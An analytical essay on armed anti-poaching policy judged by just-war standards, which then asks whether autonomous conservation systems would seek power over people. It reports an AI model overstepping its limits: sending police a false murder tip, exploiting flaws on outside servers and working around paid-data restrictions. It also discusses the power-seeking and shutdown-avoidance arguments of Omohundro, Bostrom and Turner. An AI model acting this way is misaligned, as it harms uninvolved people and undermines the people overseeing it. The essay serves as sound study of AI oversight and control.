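If armed conservation is a war, it should meet the standards for a just one. *Wars over Wildlife* (Dickman, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) applies those standards to rhino poaching in South Africa, drawing on a long tradition of thought about when war is justified and what fighters may do in it. The paper treats the standards as overlapping considerations, so a serious failure on one weakens the whole case.

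| Test | Question about killing a suspected poacher | Dickman and colleagues' answer for South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Is protecting rhinos a good enough reason? | Arguably yes |
| Legitimate authority | Did someone with the right to do so approve it? | Defensible for the army, less clear for private forces |
| Right intention | Is conservation the real aim? | Yes, if the stated aim is sincere |
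| Public declaration | Do poachers know the policy and how to avoid being shot? | No |
| Proportionality | Does the good outweigh the deaths? | Far from certain |
| Chance of success | Will the killing reduce poaching? | Doubtful, especially in the long term |
| Last resort | Have less harmful methods failed? | No separate verdict |
| Discrimination | Is this person a legitimate target? | Not if they pose no lethal threat at the time |

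**Just cause.** The political philosopher Sara Van Goozen thinks Dickman and colleagues are too quick to conclude that a war on poaching has a just cause. In *Can a ‘war on poaching’ be just?*, published on Justice Everywhere, she notes that the usual just causes are self-defence, the defence of allies and, for most theorists, humanitarian intervention. She argues that the loss of a species harms people too slowly and indirectly to count as an attack on them. A war to protect animals for their own sake might qualify, but only if very many animals were in danger, and then it would be arbitrary to count only large, popular species.

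Botswana's public statements about when its soldiers would shoot were confused, and a fisherman on the Chobe River could not have known whom to believe. The Mail & Guardian reported that the environment minister, Tshekedi Khama, said in 2013 that soldiers would shoot a suspected poacher even if he had dropped his gun and raised his hands. In Namibian Sun's *BDF has ‘no policy to kill’*, a retired general, Pius Mokgware, says that the army has no policy of shooting people who wander into restricted areas.

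Khama's version also fails by the standards of Mogomotsi and Madigele, who defend the policy but say that poachers who surrender should get a fair trial and that an inquest should follow every death.

**Proportionality.** Dickman and colleagues quote an argument from Messer, the economist who defended shoot-on-sight. He argues that very many people gain a little from knowing that a species survives, and that together these gains may outweigh the deaths of a few poachers. If a billion people would each pay one cent to save a rhino, the total would be $10 million. That is more than 150 times the $60,000 in lost wages over 40 years that the deterrence example assigned to a poacher's death. Because poorer poachers would lose less in wages, this comparison would justify killing them more easily.

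Putting a higher value on the poacher's life only increases the number of people who must each contribute a cent. The same calculation could justify killing someone for anything that enough people mildly want. Dickman and colleagues expect many readers to find Messer's conclusion disturbing. They also note that no country with an alleged shoot-on-sight policy has the death penalty for poaching, so a suspect can face a much harsher penalty than a convicted poacher.

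**Last resort.** Van Goozen lists several alternatives to killing, such as breaking up trafficking networks, providing steady work and treating local people with less hostility. Dehorning is another. A reserve that hasn't tried it can hardly say it has run out of options, since poaching fell sharply when reserves around Kruger dehorned their rhinos.

**Discrimination.** In an ordinary war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are asleep or eating lunch. If poachers are enemy fighters, rangers could presumably shoot them at home. Mogomotsi and Madigele come close to accepting this, saying that states with verified intelligence should be able to kill their targets. Van Goozen asks whether someone who occasionally hunts for food would be a target too. Discrimination also requires rangers to know whom they are shooting, and Kaziranga could not identify most of the people its guards killed.

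Dickman and colleagues conclude that neither the language nor the methods of war are currently justified against rhino poaching in South Africa. They suspect the same is true of most places with shoot-on-sight policies, and say that suspected poachers should get the same due process as any other suspect. A ranger may still shoot in self-defence when there is no other way to survive.

### If poaching is an attack on a member of the moral community

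If rhinos belong to the moral community, the set of beings whose interests count morally, then poaching one looks more like murder than theft.

The geographer Roderick Neumann, in *Moral and discursive geographies in the war for biodiversity in Africa* (2004), found no approach in environmental ethics that justifies orders to shoot poachers on sight. He attributes acceptance of these orders largely to popular media, which made wild animals seem more human and poachers, including poor people looking for small game or fish, seem less human. He writes that people came to see elephants and rhinos as "near-human cousins", a phrase Jones quotes in *Capital and Control*.

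This explains how people came to accept the killing, but it doesn't show that animals lack moral standing. The philosopher Holmes Rolston came closer than most to defending the policy. In a 1996 essay that Attfield quotes, he argued that the black rhino as a species should come first in Zimbabwe "even if this costs human lives". In *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics* (1998), he took a similar view of tigers in Nepal's Chitwan National Park, where soldiers kept out poor neighbours who wanted wood and grazing. He argued that giving up the park would feed people only temporarily, while the tigers would be lost permanently.

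Attfield agrees that some land should stay closed to settlers, but denies that a growing population is a reason to let anyone die. He also expects real conflicts between feeding people and saving species to be rare, which Rolston considers wishful thinking. *Nature above people* (2006) makes the more practical objection that conservation needs the cooperation of local people, many of whom see their exclusion as illegitimate. Rolston accepted that military power can be brutal but saw no brutality in Chitwan. In 2020, however, WWF suspended funding there over the treatment of the indigenous Chepang people.

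Even if killing a rhino were as bad as killing a person, that would not justify shooting poachers on sight. A ranger could shoot a poacher who was about to kill a rhino if nothing less would work, which is already more than the UN Principles allow. But the ranger still could not shoot a poacher who was walking away with the horn, because the rhino would already be dead and the shot would defend nobody.

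It would also commit rangers to defending animals that they now let people kill. If every animal counted equally, a ranger could shoot a farmer to save an elephant trampling the maize, or shoot a tourist who had paid to hunt a buffalo legally. Few people who call poaching an attack would accept this. If they would defend only the animals that the law protects, their argument depends on the law as well as on the animals' moral standing, and they have to answer Duffy's question about who made the law.

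Giving moral standing to the species rather than to each animal avoids some of these results, but it would let managers kill individual animals for the good of a species, as they already do when they cull. Without a limit, the same reasoning would also let them sacrifice people. Rolston did set a limit: hungry people could be kept out of a reserve only if they had another way to avoid starving.

### If an emergency suspends the ordinary limits

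The emergency argument has three steps. A species will soon die out, ordinary methods are too slow to save it, and so the usual limits on force should not apply until the danger has passed. The first two steps are empirical and may be true for a few species. The third is moral and doesn't follow from them, because most limits on force exist for situations where people are frightened and in a hurry.

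Tan (2025), in *Global Justice in Wildlife Conservation*, accepts that people have direct duties to animals, but argues that a shared crisis still leaves open who should bear the burden of dealing with it. If people all over the world want rhinos to survive, that is a reason for richer countries to pay more, not for a village beside Kruger to put up with raids.

The argument also has no built-in limit. If extinction is an infinite loss, any action with even a tiny chance of preventing it is worth any finite harm. A commander could use this to justify shooting on sight, then torturing suspects for the names of their buyers and burning the village that hid them. Tanzania's forces did much of this in Operation Tokomeza, against poachers of a species that was not about to go extinct. The limit has to come from outside the calculation, for example from a person's right not to be tortured.

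Someone also has to decide when the emergency is over. Mogomotsi and Madigele cited a projection that Africa's elephants and rhinos could be virtually extinct by 2020 unless poaching fell considerably. Rhino poaching then fell by more than half. The projection may have been reasonable, but the argument for exceptional force included no level of poaching at which the force should stop. Jooste and Ferreira's plan to buy time has no end date either, and the recent aid cuts hit community programmes that were supposed to use that time.

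Botswana's new president disarmed the wildlife department in 2018. The Institute for Security Studies' *Botswana’s elephant conservation in crisis?* reports that the stated reason was a law against civilian officials having military weapons, not a finding that the danger had passed.

Rangers and their ministers are badly placed to make this decision alone, because they hold the extra powers and usually also count the animals. A legislature could set an expiry date and require published evidence before renewing the powers. It could base renewal on a biological threshold, such as the poaching rate at which Ferreira and colleagues estimate a rhino population holds steady. Africa's rate in 2024 was well below that, so a government using this threshold would have had to explain why it still needed exceptional powers.

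Assam's 2010 notification has no such test, and the state's forest guards are still protected from prosecution even though rhino poaching in Kaziranga has almost stopped.

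## What the record suggests for autonomous systems told to protect nature

Nobody has yet put an autonomous system in charge of a protected area. The worry that such a system would gather power over people therefore depends on an argument, which runs as follows:

1. The goal is to protect animals, and what people do threatens it.
2. Anyone pursuing the goal does better by knowing where people are and limiting what they do.
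3. The tools for this, such as cameras, vehicle records, informers and powers of arrest, are useful for almost any other purpose too.
4. Each tool makes the next one cheaper or more useful, so control over people accumulates even if nobody set out to rule them.

The history of armed conservation is good evidence that surveillance tools spread and accumulate. Kruger's operations centre made each additional camera more useful. A ranger at Corbett reported a couple to the police because of a picture from a wildlife camera.

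It is less clear that protecting animals requires controlling people. Dehorning had the clearest effect of the measures used around Kruger, and it is cheap and doesn't restrict people's movement. A machine that ranked measures by rhinos saved per dollar would probably start there. But poachers still killed some dehorned rhinos, so the machine might save a few more by also watching people. It would have no reason not to, unless surveillance was expensive or its instructions ruled it out.

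### Instrumental convergence

This argument is a special case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek similar means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

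The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with their other plans. A machine could seek resources for the same kind of reason, without any desire for power.

Limiting a system's goal to one place doesn't remove its reason to expand. Bostrom points out that a hypothetical superintelligence whose goals concern only one small region of space could still use resources from elsewhere to build stronger defences around that region. On a small scale, Kruger's investigators did something similar when they gathered evidence about poachers who lived outside the park.

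A modest target may not help either. Bostrom considers a machine told to make just 32 paperclips, which could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. A machine told to keep 500 rhinos alive could go on counting and guarding them in the same way, because no count is completely certain. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had no better use for its resources. Bostrom accepts that agents often won't find it worthwhile to gather more resources if doing so is expensive or if they have rivals of similar strength, and both conditions have always been present in parks.

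David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who concludes that AI would disempower humanity has to show that many agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

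Most rangers and soldiers presumably had values besides stopping poaching, yet the forces in Tanzania's Operation Tokomeza tortured villagers. Critics saw a similar risk in Kruger's emphasis on daily rhino deaths. Other values seem to be an unreliable restraint when an organisation rewards a single number. But conservation forces gained power over parks and the villages around them, and none tried to take over a country, which supports Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it.

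### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. They define the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (V − R)

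V is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from that state. R is the reward for the state itself, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers. An agent that can choose among nine states has a power of 0.9.

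To show that most goals favour keeping options open, Turner and colleagues swap the rewards between states. Suppose a far-sighted machine can end up shut down, stationed in the north of a park, or stationed in the south, and these outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the machine does best by avoiding shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many orders favour the larger set as the smaller.

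The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and always acts optimally, which real systems rarely do. Later versions of the theory relax both assumptions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

A harder problem is that the theorem gives every ordering of rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose a goal on purpose. Thorstad illustrates this weakness with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Instead of one shutdown state, engineers give the machine a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the theorem's reasoning most machines should go there and stay. If they would, engineers could easily fix the danger by building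 a Dreamland. If they would instead avoid it as another kind of shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concluding that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much. Often nobody can say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, and nobody has ever had that chance in a park.

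The theorem is also of limited use for conservation, because it mainly helps when nobody knows the goal. In conservation the goal is known, so researchers can study directly whether controlling people keeps rhinos alive. Patrols probably help, but the study of reserves around Kruger found no clear effect from detection cameras. Parks bought the cameras anyway, which suggests that surveillance didn't grow only because it was useful for protecting rhinos.

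### Other reasons the forces grew

States and armies had their own reasons to want more power in parks. South Africa's army needed a new mission after apartheid, arms companies gained publicity from their donations, and Uganda's government values its wildlife authority partly for regime security. Parks also earn money from wildlife tourism, and commanders have their careers to consider. A machine would have none of these motives unless people built it to serve them. If these motives explain most of the build-up, the record is much better evidence about institutions than about the goal of protecting nature.

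Many protected areas never militarized. Most European parks have wardens without military weapons, and Namibia's conservancies relied heavily on local game guards and on sharing income. This is evidence against the idea that conservation inevitably leads to armed control, but it is not strong evidence against instrumental convergence, because a park without rhinos or armed gangs has little use for surveillance drones. Both explanations predict that forces will grow most where horn and ivory are valuable.

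When poaching falls, an agency that cared only about living rhinos would spend less on guards, who are expensive, and more on whatever would save the most animals next. Officials in Assam and South Africa instead kept their powers or asked for more resources. Caution may explain some of this, because poachers could return, but the budgets, habits and politics of human institutions probably explain a good deal of it.

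A machine could still produce the same result for a different reason. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it might keep every camera on because each one slightly reduces the chance of losing a rhino and costs almost nothing to run.

### Whether a machine would be safer than a guard

A guard who meets an armed gang at night may have seconds to decide whether to shoot, and could die by waiting. A drone can wait because its owners could replace it if someone shot it down. It also would not be frightened, or angry about a dead colleague.

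This also removes the usual legal reason for shooting. Under the UN's Basic Principles, officials may fire at people only to protect life, and a drone can't claim self-defense. If no rangers were nearby, someone would rarely be about to kill or seriously injure a person, so an armed drone that followed the Principles would hardly ever shoot in a park. The main danger is that a government might write looser rules for machines than for people, as several governments have already loosened the rules for rangers.

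A machine might also identify people better than a frightened guard does. In 2013, guards in Kaziranga shot Gaonburha Kealing, a young man with severe learning difficulties. Good thermal and optical cameras might have shown them that he was probably looking for cattle. But better cameras can't reveal whether someone has a right to be in a forest, and a system that treated every intruder as a poacher would repeat the park director's mistake.

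Small error rates also become important when a machine acts on everyone it sees. Suppose 200 people a day walk past a set of armed devices, and the devices wrongly attack one passer-by in every 10,000:

200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3 people a year

At 99.99% accuracy, which is far better than most detectors now in parks achieve, the devices would still attack an innocent person about every seven weeks.

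Human forces have limits that machines might not. Rangers need sleep, and even Kruger has few of them for its size. They also cost money, so the American aid cuts of 2025 could shrink programmes that no court or parliament had managed to restrain. Machines need batteries, repairs and replacements, which are still expensive in remote forests, but their costs are likely to fall faster than wages. A park could then afford to watch many people it now ignores for lack of rangers.

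Rangers' consciences also limit enforcement. Some rangers in Kruger told Lunstrum that they understood why a poor man would take poaching work, and any of them could have let a poacher go. A guard in Kaziranga talked to the BBC about his orders, and WWF's field staff reported allegations of abuse in Salonga. Replacing these people with machines would leave fewer insiders who could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. It would also remove the insiders who sell patrol positions to poachers, so managers would have a legitimate reason to prefer machines.

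On balance, machines look safer than guards in a single encounter, as long as the rules on force are strict. But an enforcement system run by machines looks more dangerous than one run by people, because cost, exhaustion and reluctant staff have limited human forces at least as much as formal oversight has, and those limits would restrain machines less.

### Machines that already kill pests

Conservationists already use machines that kill without a person approving each death, although only against pest animals. The Felixer, made in Australia, is a box that land managers place beside a track to kill feral cats, which have helped drive many native mammals to extinction. Lasers measure the shape of whatever walks past. If the shape matches a cat's, the box squirts poisonous gel onto the animal's fur, and the cat swallows the gel when it grooms itself. Managers can first set the device to take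 only photographs, to see which animals it would have poisoned.

Engineers at the Queensland University of Technology presented an underwater robot called COTSbot in 2015. It uses a camera to recognise crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef, and injects them with bile salts. For the first tests on live starfish, the team planned to have a person confirm each identification before the robot could inject. A successor, RangerBot, can also map the reef and monitor water quality.

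The Felixer and a COTSbot that works without this confirmation both fit the definition of an autonomous system. Neither shows any sign of gathering power, which is good evidence that autonomy alone isn't the danger. Their goals are narrow, they don't make long-term plans, and they can't acquire anything.

These devices also work under unusually easy conditions. The law allows people to kill the target species, and a starfish looks much the same to everyone. Cats are harder, because a lost pet has the same shape as a feral cat. They differ in ownership, which lasers can't measure, so managers have to keep the devices away from houses. A device built to detect poachers would have the same problem, because poachers and villagers also have the same shape.

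### Proposals for land that software manages

The geographer William Adams, who co-wrote the camera-trap survey, uses the phrase "conservation by algorithm" for the growing influence of digital data and software on decisions about what to protect and how. People still make most of these decisions, but managers may find it hard to overrule a risk map, and villagers whose paths appear on it may never learn that the map exists.

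In 2017, the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis asked whether a deep-learning system could look after a wild place without direct human intervention. Conservationists now maintain many wild places by weeding, culling, burning and planting, which makes the places less wild. The proposed system would take over that work and learn its own methods, possibly ones its designers would not understand. The three proposed it to explore technical and ethical questions, and nobody has built such a system.

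Their proposal changes the argument about power. A machine that protects rhinos only has to stop people who harm them, so it could ignore a woman collecting firewood. If the goal is land free of human influence, her presence is itself a failure, and the machine would have a direct reason to keep everyone out. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of instrumental convergence.

Anyone who wrote the goal for an autonomous system told to protect a forest would have to decide whether the people who live in the forest belong there, and the system could then enforce that decision for decades. Governments made much the same choice under fortress conservation when they removed the Batwa from their forests.

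### AI models that worked around restrictions

Current AI models offer some evidence about how well instructions restrain a machine. Thorstad doubts that capable systems would pursue a goal regardless of the harm, since language models understand moral limits well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

However, a model's answer about an imaginary case may not predict what it does during a task. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False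 Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

These incidents are evidence that a model can carry out its task in ways its instructions don't rule out. None of them was an attempt to gain power over anyone, and the police never investigated the tip because it went to spam. The same behavior could do more harm in a conservation system with access to a police tip line, since a false report about a villager near Kruger might lead to an armed raid.

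Researchers can test for this before giving a system real authority. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) includes a scenario in which an AI organising a climate conference notices that influential sceptics plan to attend and might disrupt it. A second model scores the answer from 0 to 1 according to how far the AI adopts harmful intermediate goals that nobody asked for, such as deception or acquiring resources. A version for parks could replace the sceptics with herders who keep crossing the boundary, and check whether the model suggests talking to them or tracking them.

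### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet deals specifically with weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states at a UN conference agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

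Even binding rules might not apply in parks, because the talks take place under a treaty on weapons in armed conflict and most anti-poaching work happens in countries at peace. National law and the UN Basic Principles would still apply there, but the Principles were written for human officials. A government that armed a machine would have to say who must give warnings, get help for the wounded and answer for unlawful shootings.

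### Questions for anyone who builds such a system

**Who may widen the target list?** Powers created for one threat tend to spread to others. Assam's legal protection for forest guards, a response to rhino poaching, also covers guards who shoot suspected timber thieves. An operator of an autonomous system might make a similar change in minutes by adding a category to a menu. The agency that runs the system should therefore need another body's approval to add targets, especially categories of people. The Claude incident also suggests that designers should list what a system may do and block everything else, because a list of forbidden acts will always miss something.

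If a park allows armed machines at all, they should need human approval before they shoot. A system should also need approval before it follows a person, reports someone to the police or links a car to earlier journeys, because these actions can do serious harm too. Even unarmed drones made the women at Corbett drop their firewood and run. Approval is only useful if the person giving it has time to look at the evidence and can refuse without being punished. Someone who had to judge more than 100 gunshot alarms a day, nearly all of them false, would soon approve or reject them without listening.

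Assam's notification has no end date, and a Ugandan speaker's order to halt evictions apparently had no effect. An autonomous system's permissions, like rangers' emergency powers, should lapse on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them, so that no one has to overcome opposition to switch the system off. The system should not supply the only evidence for its own renewal, since an error in its rhino count could keep it running indefinitely.

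An independent body should hold a copy of an autonomous system's logs that the operator can't edit, and defence lawyers should be able to get the entries about their clients. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic was studying its models' behaviour and later published the mistake, yet it took more than ten weeks to find it. South African agencies, by contrast, have not disclosed who has access to their park surveillance data.
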